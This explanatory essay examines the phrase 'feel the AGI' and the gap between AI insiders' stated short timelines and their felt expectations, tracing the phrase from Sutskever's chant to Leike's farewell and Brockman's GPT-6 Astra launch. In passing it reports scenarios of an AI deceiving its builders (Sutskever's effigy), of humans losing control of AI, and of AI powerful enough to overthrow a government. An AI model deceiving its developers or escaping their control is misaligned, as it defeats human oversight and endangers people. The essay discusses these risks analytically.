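# "Feel the AGI": felt and abstract belief in imminent advanced AI inside AI companies

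## What does it mean to believe that AGI is near without feeling it?

"Feel the AGI" began as a chant at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. People in and around the AI industry now use it to mean expecting very capable AI soon, emotionally as well as intellectually. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. The phrase only makes sense if what people feel about AGI can differ from what they believe in the abstract.

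Suppose a researcher writes in a survey that AGI will "more likely than not" arrive within three years, and can defend the answer for an hour. A few months later, a new model takes an afternoon to solve a problem for which she had set aside a fortnight. She is so startled that she walks around the office telling people. Yet her estimate implied that something like this would happen soon, because a model would have to do a fortnight's research for the first time well before AI could match people across most intellectual work. That same spring, she began a five-year project that makes little sense unless her estimate is wrong. People who work on AI would say that she believes intellectually, but not in her gut, that AGI is near.

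Her estimate is a *timeline*, a view of when AI will reach a given level, and a short one because it falls within a few years. It also expresses a *credence*, a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1; "more likely than not" means a credence above 0.5. Both are part of her *explicit belief*, which is what she asserts or assigns a probability to when asked to reason about the question. Her *felt expectation* is what she is emotionally and habitually prepared for. It shows in what surprises her, what she can picture, and what she worries about and plans for unprompted. The *felt-belief gap* is the difference between her explicit belief that advanced AI is near and her felt expectation.

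The gap is between a person's own estimate and their own feelings, so it can exist whether or not the estimate is any good. Even someone who gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2029 may feel no more affected by that prospect than by a possible meteor strike. Feeling can also exceed the estimate, as when someone comes home from a product demonstration sure that the world is about to change but, when asked for a probability, writes 10%. The usual complaint is that people feel less than their arguments warrant. This matters most at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because their staff decide what to build and how fast.

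### What "AGI" refers to

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans, or how much work counts as "most".

The vagueness became a practical matter on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing". He thought it "not unreasonable to feel" that its era had begun, and when asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term. OpenAI did have a commercial reason to say that the era had arrived,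 but that doesn't show that Brockman was insincere.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, went further and said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Researchers have proposed many tests, including Alan Turing's imitation game, which judges conversation, and a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, of which a system should complete at least eight. Even on a single benchmark, scores can depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, where an AI must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without written instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that even a perfect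 score would not prove AGI.

People who have thought about the term for decades disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Musser collected several views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived when models acquired language, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks today's systems fail on generality, since a truly intelligent one would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, had been using Astra and found that it was faster than he was, but lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself.

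So two colleagues can both say that they feel the AGI but expect different things. One may expect a better version of the assistant she already uses, while the other expects paid research work to end. Forecasters partly avoid this problem by choosing narrower milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The choice is strange to imagine, but it gives people who expect the milestone a shared idea of what they are expecting.

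### The argument that people accept

The case for short timelines starts with computing power. For years, models trained with more of it have improved, and researchers have been able to predict much of the improvement. As models improve, they can finish longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). By this measure, the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every few months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to harder and more open-ended work. AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities there were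 advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). If faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research further, the process can feed itself, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. Anyone who expects these trends to continue for even a few years ends up with a short timeline.

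The evidence has weaknesses. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, so the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, may not carry over to work that needs judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI on real work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers have to take much of its account on trust. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported OpenAI's own figure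 of 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday, which measures how much the agents work but not what the work is worth.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the short timelines and gives 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He doubts the feedback loop, particularly whether better AI could keep getting far more progress out of a fixed stock of chips and data. Even so, he gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. The estimate discussed in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast was about thirty years until full automation of remote work.

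Lifland and colleagues now think their Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), many people in AI and AI safety expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, superintelligence (AI far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task) to follow quickly, and the world to change radically very soon after that. Williams points out that each of these claims combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A person could therefore feel the direction, and never doubt that next year's models will be better, while believing in the speed only abstractly.

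Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The company's safety policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. The filing is a clear example of explicit belief without feeling, because lawyers can draft such a sentence and executives can sign it without anyone involved picturing what it describes.

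### Expecting AGI, expecting harm and being upset

"Feel the AGI" is about whether very capable AI will arrive. People discussing AI tend to confuse that question with whether its arrival will go badly, and with how distressed the speaker is.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, made this mistake himself when he introduced Erdil's opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo objected. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, but he does not think that everyone will probably be dead by then. In his summary of the debate, Patel separates the disagreement over when AGI will arrive from the one over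 how well future AIs will treat people.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives separate odds for the arrival of powerful AI and for its *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend and to act on acceptable values. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

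A little arithmetic shows why the separation matters. The probability that AGI arrives and goes badly is the probability that it arrives, multiplied by the probability that it goes badly if it does:

P(arrives and goes badly) = P(arrives) × P(goes badly, given that it arrives)

Two people can give the same probability of an AI catastrophe while disagreeing about whether AGI is near. One might put 0.9 on AGI within five years and 0.1 on disaster if it comes, while the other puts 0.1 on AGI and 0.9 on disaster. Both would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.09.

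Distress is an even worse guide to whether someone feels that AGI is near. A person can reasonably lie awake over a catastrophe she gives a one-in-twenty chance, because the stakes are so high. Someone else can be nearly certain that AGI will come within two years and look forward to it. Brockman's "welcome" doesn't sound like dread, but it would be odd to conclude that he expects less of the technology than a colleague who is losing sleep. Worry can be a sign of felt expectation only when it is about AGI actually arriving.

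### Signs of a felt expectation

Nobody can observe a felt expectation directly. Other people have to infer it from what someone says and does, and to a fair extent the person herself has to infer it the same way.

Surprise is the obvious sign that someone believes something without feeling it. Information theory measures the surprise of an event as −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the person gave it beforehand. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. An event to which someone gave a probability of 0.6 has about 0.7 bits, so if she really expected it that strongly, it should surprise her less than the coin does. If she gasps, her feeling probably doesn't match her estimate.

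But this works only if she had estimated the probability of that particular event. Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration at Anthropic "very unexpected". They inferred from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its rate without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November 2026. An event with a 4% chance carries about 4.6 bits of surprise, nearly as much as five heads in a row. Their surprise was therefore consistent with their written forecast, and the problem was in the forecast. The imaginary researcher's case is less clear than it first looked, because "within three years" doesn't commit her to any particular probability that a model will do a fortnight's research this spring. Her calm is also ambiguous, since it may come from having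 expected the feat or from not having understood how hard it was.

Vividness means that a person can picture the thing in detail and that it seems real to her. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes something like this in *An Alien Mind* (2026). In mid-2023, after the first results that made him confident of being able to scale up the training of reasoning models, he and a colleague spent the night at the office. By his account they were "trying to process" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves, whose shape they could already make out, rather than thinking about benchmarks or products. This is a very clear description of belief sinking in, though he wrote it three years later, in an essay calling for stronger safeguards. He also recalls expecting such machines within "our lifetime", which is much looser than expecting them within three years. Films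 can make advanced AI vivid even to people who don't expect it at all. Millions of people can picture Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, and Musser notes that both Skynet and HAL 9000, its counterpart in *2001*, came with exact start dates.

Unprompted planning is harder to fake. For example, someone may take AGI into account when choosing a degree, a mortgage or a date for having children, although nobody has raised the subject. The absence of such plans is limited evidence that the feeling is missing. The researcher with a credence of 0.6 in AGI within three years still gives 0.4 to it not arriving by then, so she has reason to save for a pension. The presence of such plans can also mislead, since a conscientious person may work out what her estimate implies and plan accordingly while feeling little.

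The most public sign is a change in priorities, as when a researcher drops a line of work, changes jobs, or argues against her employer's interest. Pachocki called for an industry-wide slowdown on the same day that OpenAI published its figure for agent workdays, and a chief scientist doesn't do that lightly. Still, people also change their work for money, for prestige, or because a manager told them to, and a whole company's priorities are very weak evidence of what anyone there feels. heise online observed in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) that the principles published that year by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put less weight on AGI than the 2018 Charter had. It would be a mistake to infer that people at OpenAI expected AGI less in 2026, since Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era a few months later.

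These signs are stronger evidence in combination, especially alongside a dated forecast of a specific feat. Suppose the researcher had put a 70% probability on a model solving her two-week problem by the summer. If she then gasped when it did and went on planning as before, the natural explanation would be a gap between what she believed and what she felt. Her five-year project would be weaker evidence, because she may have started it only because she was offered a five-year grant.

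## Where did "feel the AGI" come from, and how has its use changed?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, made "feel the AGI" popular inside the company. The public learned of the phrase in November 2023 from an article in *The Atlantic* by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, published within days of the OpenAI board firing Sam Altman. Three employees who had worked with Sutskever told them that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader as he came to think AGI was close, and that he constantly repeated the phrase. He led the staff in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party, and employees made it into a reaction emoji on Slack.

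The party took place weeks after ChatGPT launched. By then OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model that it released in March 2023. Many of the people chanting therefore knew more about what was coming than almost anyone outside the company.

### The chant and the effigy

Hao and Warzel also reported that, for a leadership retreat in 2023, Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy from a local artist to represent an unaligned AI, and then set fire to it. Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) gives a fuller account, in which Sutskever tells OpenAI's senior scientists that the effigy stands for an AGI they had built and thought was aligned, but then discovered was deceiving them. He says that OpenAI has a duty to destroy it.

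Later accounts differ on where the chant took place. MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* places it at team meetings, cautiously saying that Sutskever "is said to have led" it. Retellings that place it at a retreat probably confuse it with the effigy incident. The holiday party has the best support because Hao and Warzel had talked to people who worked at OpenAI, but their account is second-hand and doesn't name its sources. Willison's (2023) blog post, also called *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, pointed out that Hao was already researching her book at the time. The book drew on interviews with some 90 current and former employees, according to Fortune (2025). Many people could therefore have corrected a false story, but the interview count doesn't show how many of them were at the party.

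The article's timing probably affected how readers understood the phrase. Readers wanted to know why the board had fired Altman, and Willison thought the article strongly supported the theory that people at OpenAI disagreed deeply about whether to sell the technology quickly or proceed with caution. Outsiders therefore first encountered "feel the AGI" as a clue to a boardroom fight, in a portrait of one side's most fervent member. A reporter visiting in a quieter month might have treated the chant as an office joke.

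The phrase was partly a joke. Paul Roetzer, who runs a company that teaches marketers about AI, says in Marketing AI Institute's *Ilya Sutskever's Surprise Departure from OpenAI* that OpenAI's staff often used it in "tongue-in-cheek ways", but that it also had a serious meaning. To feel the AGI, in his account, was to refuse to forget how wild it is that AI can already do what it does, and to recognise that it has much further to go, with no obvious ceiling at the human level. This describes a felt expectation well. Refusing to forget implies that staying amazed takes effort even for people who build the technology, because people quickly get used to things.

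Sutskever seems to have meant it. In 2023 he told his team that OpenAI would definitely build a bunker before it released AGI. What the employees meant is much harder to tell. People who join a chant at an office party, led by a famous scientist who is also their boss, may believe it, or they may be tipsy or just being polite. The effigy is also poor evidence of belief that AGI was near, because it was about whether an AGI would be trustworthy, and a person could take that worry very seriously while thinking AGI was twenty years away.

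### Leike's farewell

On 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Jan Leike resigned the same week. The two had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out within four years how to build superintelligent AI safely. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team, but dissolved it after they left.

Sutskever's parting message praised Altman and Brockman, while Leike criticized the company in his, a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling the staff to "learn to feel the AGI" and to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're building."

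Eighteen months earlier, people had chanted the same words as a cheer, assuming that everyone in the room already felt the AGI or would by the end of the evening. Leike's "learn to" implied that his readers didn't feel it yet. They worked at a company whose stated mission was to build AGI, had mostly joined because they believed in it, and used an emoji of the phrase. He was telling them that they repeated the slogan without having the feeling. His second sentence gave them a way to check, since people who really expected to build something so powerful would behave more gravely than he thought they were behaving.

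An interview from the same week gives some idea of his complaint. Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, another of OpenAI's co-founders, what was holding AI back, and Schulman named few lasting obstacles. Patel suggested that OpenAI should then be planning for the possibility of AGI very soon. "I think that would be reasonable," Schulman replied. When Patel asked what the plan was, Schulman said that if AGI came sooner than expected, it might be wise to slow down until people could deal with it safely. Roetzer concluded, "Basically, he has no idea. No plan." That may be unfair, since Schulman was answering a hard question on the spot and OpenAI might have had plans he couldn't discuss. But his first answer sounds like abstract agreement, and someone who had been lying awake over the possibility would presumably have had more to say.

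Leike took a financial risk by criticizing OpenAI, because some of its contracts appeared to let it take back the equity of former employees who disparaged it. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, but he may still have been wrong about his colleagues. He had just lost a long argument over priorities, and people who lose such arguments often conclude that the winners never understood what was at stake. Some of the staff may have felt the AGI as keenly as he did and thought that releasing products was the best way to prepare the world for it.

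His reproach also works only on people who share his premise. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, regularly argued that nobody had yet worked out how to design a superintelligent system and that people were exaggerating the danger. Telling LeCun to feel the AGI would have been pointless, because he did not believe, even in the abstract, that it was imminent.

### From testers to newspapers

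Altman used the phrase for a different purpose in February 2025. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, he wrote on X that trying it had been much more of a "feel the AGI" moment for "high-taste testers" than he had expected. When the model came out, he warned that it was giant and expensive and would not "crush benchmarks", but said it had a magic he hadn't felt before.

GPT-4.5 was costly and didn't top the benchmarks, so Altman cited testers' feelings about it instead. There was a reasonable case for this, because standard benchmarks in early 2025 mostly measured mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and a model could become a better writer or a wiser adviser without scoring much higher on them. Altman said that GPT-4.5 was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person. But he didn't say how many testers there had been or what they had tried, and calling them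 "high-taste" made it harder for sceptics to object, because customers who felt nothing could be told they lacked taste. In April OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers that summer, since a newer model did about as well or better on many tasks for much less money.

What people were supposed to feel had also changed, from a future machine in Sutskever's refrain to one that Altman's testers were already using.

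Journalists adopted the phrase within weeks. In March 2025 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, wrote that people in San Francisco talked about "feeling the A.G.I.", and made clear that he now agreed with them. He expected at least one company to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that it had built AGI, and thought the arguments over whether it counted mostly wouldn't matter. CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview by Camille Bromley in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, lists him with Ezra Klein, Casey Newton and Joshua Rothman as prominent journalists urging people to take AGI seriously. Klein had written that "person after person" from the AI labs and from government was telling him that AGI really was about to arrive.

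Roose's column mostly set out beliefs and the reasons for them, despite its talk of feeling. He pointed out that insiders were alarmed and that models kept improving, and argued that it was better to prepare too much than too little. A reader could agree with all of this without feeling anything. Klein relied on the testimony of people he had good reason to think well informed, which can also make someone more confident in a claim without changing how they feel about it. By this point "feeling the AGI" could simply mean accepting the argument for short timelines, although the phrase had caught on because it seemed to name something more than that.

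People in the industry already had a better term for accepting the argument: "AGI-pilled", which describes someone who has become convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. The suffix is internet slang and goes back to the red pill in *The Matrix*, which shows whoever swallows it that the world they have been living in is an illusion. People usually use the term to describe someone else's conversion, and they apply it to investors, civil servants and whole companies. The researcher with the three-year estimate and the five-year project is plainly AGI-pilled, but it is unclear whether she feels the AGI.

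Both expressions imply that AGI is coming, since taking the red pill means learning the truth and urging people to feel something implies that it is there. This was a large part of what bothered Max Read, the technology critic Bromley was interviewing. He told journalists that they could report that AI works and is powerful, but "just don't say, Are you feeling the AGI?" He thought anyone who said that became part of the industry, because AGI had no accepted, measurable definition and talk of it helped companies raise money. He also disliked the idea of a single threshold, with everyone waking up one morning and agreeing that AGI had arrived, which he traced to Frankenstein's monster and the movies.

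Read's objection to the definition, that no one can tell what would count as being wrong, is stronger than his objection to the money. OpenAI profits from the belief, which is a reason to check it carefully, but that doesn't bear on whether Roose's reasons were good, and Roose had no stake in the company. Other critics have gone further than Read. An MIT Technology Review essay, published in a series on conspiracy theories, compares waiting for AGI to waiting for the Second Coming.

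### "Welcome to the AGI era"

By the late summer of 2026, Altman had apparently tired of the term "AGI". On the *Sources* podcast he called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Days later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era. AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release* includes the opening of *The Guardian*'s report, which reported the two remarks together.

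The two men were closer than they sounded, since neither still thought of AGI as a measurable threshold that a model could cross, but the apparent contradiction was certainly clumsy public relations. Brockman had once expected a single big moment, but now said that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, as Fortune (2026) reported. He suggested that its era might begin with computer use, meaning AI that operates ordinary software through the screen as a person does. He had been thinking about that ability since he started at OpenAI in 2015. Before AI could do this, engineers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted it to use.

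TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," though Fried notes that he left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified. His other statements were less definite. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he predicts that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. 卜's *OpenAI总裁* ("OpenAI's president") summarises in Chinese an interview recorded before the launch, in which he said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Siegler noticed that Brockman and Altman were both already describing the moment in hindsight. In September 2026, nobody could refute a claim about what people would later say about that month.

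Brockman's most quoted sentence is similarly hedged. Saying it is "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era has begun gives people permission to feel it but commits him to very little. The lack of an agreed test is a good objection to anyone who claims to have detected AGI, but it has little force against someone who says only that a feeling is reasonable.

Brockman could not have been so relaxed about the word "AGI" under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer. Read explained in 2025 that OpenAI could end the relationship once its board declared AGI. By the Astra launch the word no longer had any contractual effect, as Brockman pointed out in the answer in which he called AGI a "spiritual concept". Hao and Warzel's sources had also used the word "spiritual" to describe Sutskever in 2022. In his case it seems to have meant awe at something about to happen, whereas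 Brockman mainly meant that nothing legal or technical depended on the term AGI.

The people at the launch may still have felt a great deal. Brockman had waited eleven years to see a computer do these things, and he may well have been moved. But the welcome didn't require anyone to do anything. Only weeks earlier, a serious safety incident involving other models in development had led OpenAI to pause Astra's training, so Leike might have expected a more serious tone. On the other hand, by early October OpenAI had dropped the planned release of Astra's successor because of safety concerns, so the tone of a launch is a poor guide to how seriously a company takes its models.

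Customers may not have noticed much change. OpenAI at first limited Astra to a set of business users, and Brockman admitted in the same pre-launch interview that people who use a chatbot only to replace a search engine may not feel the benefit of a smarter model. Siegler wondered why, if AGI was here, his computer still couldn't arrange to get his mother home from the airport, and he predicted that nothing would change overnight.

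### Four uses

People have used "feel the AGI" and its offshoots in at least four ways, and what a listener can infer about the speaker's expectations depends on the use.

The chant at the holiday party was a bonding ritual. People can join in a chant without believing anything in particular, as they do with hymns and football songs. Sutskever may have been expressing a real expectation, and the chant may even have created one in some of the others, but the people shouting it weren't claiming to hold that expectation.

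When Altman wrote that testers had experienced a "feel the AGI" moment, he was reporting that they were impressed, which is a feeling about something that had just happened. Their reaction may even suggest that they hadn't felt beforehand that such a model was coming, because people who fully expect a model to be that good aren't very surprised when it is. They might have expected more of the next model afterward, but Altman didn't say whether they did.

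Leike's farewell used the phrase as a moral demand, and of the four uses it is the most closely connected with felt expectation. It implies that he felt that expectation himself, that his colleagues ought to, and that too many of them did not. It is also the only use in which the feeling is supposed to make people act differently. Leike knew the colleagues he was accusing well, but he was angry with their employer, and the only evidence he gave about what they felt was how the company behaved.

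Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" was a sales line, though he may also have meant more by it. Someone can accept that AGI is here, or nearly here, and buy a subscription without expecting anything further to happen. Sales messages can also express feelings or beliefs. Altman's post about the testers promoted GPT-4.5 as well as reporting a reaction to it, and Brockman stated his personal belief that "we're there" during a product launch.

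So the phrase's popularity at OpenAI is weak evidence that staff there expect AGI at a gut level. A search of the company's Slack for the emoji would turn up many jokes and some congratulations on a good demonstration. The staff Leike had in mind might have been among the emoji's heaviest users.

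## Do people who accept the argument for short timelines really fail to feel it?

At least some people who accept the argument for short timelines do fail to feel it, and a few have described this in convincing detail. But nobody seems to have counted them, and most of the accounts come from people who were trying to persuade their readers of something.

### Carlsmith's unconvinced gut

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the fullest account in May 2023. He first heard the idea that AI might destroy humanity in 2013, from someone at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford whom he met at a picnic. Carlsmith laughed and asked whether this was like the film *I, Robot*, but the other man didn't laugh. Carlsmith read up on the subject, decided the argument was strong enough to take seriously, and later went to work at the same institute.

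The danger from AI still felt abstract to him. When he thought about nuclear war he saw charred cities, and when he thought about engineered diseases he saw hazmat suits and body bags. For AI he had only "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. Late one night he asked a man passing through the institute's kitchen how he should picture AI killing them, but the man's answer, "whirling knives", didn't help much.

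Some of the people Carlsmith met in the field were viscerally frightened or depressed. Many others weren't, and as far as he could tell they weren't suppressing fear to protect their mental health. They were convinced intellectually, but at a gut level they "still expected, you know, normality."

All of this concerns danger, and someone can fully expect AI to become very capable without picturing it killing her. Carlsmith's account of language models bears more directly on timelines. He had followed the research, knew that models improved predictably with scale, and had no particular theory of why they would stop. He expected them, "in the abstract", to get better fast. Yet he says some part of him was still surprised when he first tried the models of early 2023, and his gut did "a bunch of updating" towards thinking that this was the real deal.

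He noticed the same thing with much simpler predictions. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but had never imagined that people would talk to a much smarter AI until one answered him aloud in a human-sounding voice. He also dreamed that he was at the launch of a new AI, which instantly wrote each guest a message so personal that no familiar intelligence could have produced it. In the dream he thought, "it's just like they said." When he woke up, he wondered who "they" were, since he had been one of the people saying it.

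Carlsmith's best-documented example is about a different subject, whether we live in a computer simulation. In 2022 a friend remarked to him that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in simulations, and he didn't doubt it. The following April, researchers published a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a small world like the video game *The Sims* and held a Valentine's Day party. He looked at the picture and felt his gut shift towards thinking that he was in a simulation himself. He says he would have put a "very high" probability on seeing such a thing. If that means 95%, the paper should have surprised him by less than a tenth of a bit, but it still moved him. Few other accounts of the gap between belief and feeling include a prediction someone made aloud beforehand.

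Carlsmith's admission is easy to believe because it was awkward for him. He was arguing that people should worry about AI, and a sceptic could fairly reply that even he hadn't managed to worry. But the admission also helped his argument, since he wanted readers to put less trust in a gut feeling of calm, and his own story was one of his main examples.

The larger problem is that his acquaintances were people working on the risks of AI, and he wasn't employed at a frontier developer at the time. (He is now on Anthropic's technical staff, according to a list of people who signed a public statement by AI company employees, which akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*.) People who train models see new abilities months before anyone else. That might make AGI more vivid to them than it was to him, a philosopher looking out of a bus window at farmland and trying to imagine it covered in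 computers, but it might also make each new ability seem routine.

### Accounts from inside the companies

Pachocki, who was building the models, seems to have had the same experience during his night at the OpenAI office in 2023. By his account, people at OpenAI had "deeply internalized" around 2017 that computing power drives progress in AI, but six years later he still needed a night to take in that machines smarter than him were coming. He and his colleague also spent the night wondering how to alert people to what they had seen, so they apparently thought most people hadn't taken it in either.

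But the night followed a real discovery, so Pachocki's explicit belief presumably changed on the same day as his feelings. A researcher whose probability has just jumped from, say, 40% to 80% has good reason to stay up late, even if their feelings matched their beliefs beforehand.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* that June. In the last essay, *Parting Thoughts*, he writes that he had taken ideas about AGI seriously a few years earlier, but they were "abstract, quarantined in models and probability estimates". Now they felt "extremely visceral". He writes that he could more or less name the huge cluster of chips on which a company would train AGI, and say when it would be ready. He also had a rough idea of the algorithms, the unsolved problems and the people who would matter.

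This is the clearest before-and-after description by anyone who has worked at a frontier developer, and it is about AGI arriving. It is ambiguous in the same way as Pachocki's night, because knowing the site and the date is also evidence that AGI will arrive. Still, Aschenbrenner describes the same idea going from a spreadsheet to something he could see, and doesn't describe becoming more confident in it.

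He also says he went "all-in leveraged long Nvidia in early 2023", meaning he borrowed money to bet on the leading maker of AI chips. He doesn't say whether AGI already felt visceral to him then. If it didn't, he staked everything on an abstract belief, and feeling is less necessary for bold action than people who talk about "feeling the AGI" tend to assume.

Aschenbrenner had a financial reason to make the story dramatic. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, and investors presumably favour a manager who seems able to predict the future. He guessed that perhaps a few hundred people in the world realised what was about to happen. The frontier developers already employed thousands, so his guess implies that most of their staff hadn't realised it. He doesn't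 explain where the number came from.

Sam Altman gave a smaller example in February 2026, when he said of using his own company's AI tools, "I felt a little useless, and it was sad" (Lichtenberg, 2026, in *Fortune*). *AI's biggest champions are feeling "useless" and "sad"* (Axios, 2026) described a happy-but-sad mood among technology executives generally. OpenAI exists to build AGI, which could presumably do Altman's job too. He may have believed this for ten years and felt it only when a program did something better than he could. But his sadness is also compatible with having expected this, since people grieve over deaths they have expected for months.

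Accounts differ. Jan Leike implied in his May 2024 farewell that many of OpenAI's staff didn't feel the AGI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave nearly the opposite impression when he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Coxon was writing about harm, but anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone that soon must also think it could become very powerful by then, and "earnestly" suggests more than abstract agreement.

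Both men may have been right, since they had worked at different companies and AI improved greatly in the two years between their resignations. Both were also leaving in protest, and each described his colleagues in the way that best suited that protest.

Feeling doesn't always lag behind belief, either. Aschenbrenner opens his last essay with a recollection by James Chadwick, the physicist whose 1941 report convinced people that an atomic bomb was feasible. Chadwick realised that spring that the bomb was inevitable. He had many sleepless nights and started taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later. He seems to have believed it and felt it at more or less the same time. There may well be AI researchers like him, who have had no reason to write about a gap they never experienced.

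### People who have stopped saving

What people do with their money should be easier to check than what they say they feel. *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, an essay published in *The Atlantic* in August 2025, judges belief by behavior in this way. It says that the rational response for someone who is genuinely "AGI-pilled" is probably some combination of "building a bunker, quitting your job, and joining the cause." On this view, people who say that AGI is near but keep paying into a pension don't really believe what they say.

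Some people who accept short timelines do act on them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years, hasn't paid into his retirement account for about a decade. He said on a podcast that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. Gioino reports that Soares compares his confidence to expecting to lose a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, because he is sure of the result but not of which piece will deliver checkmate.

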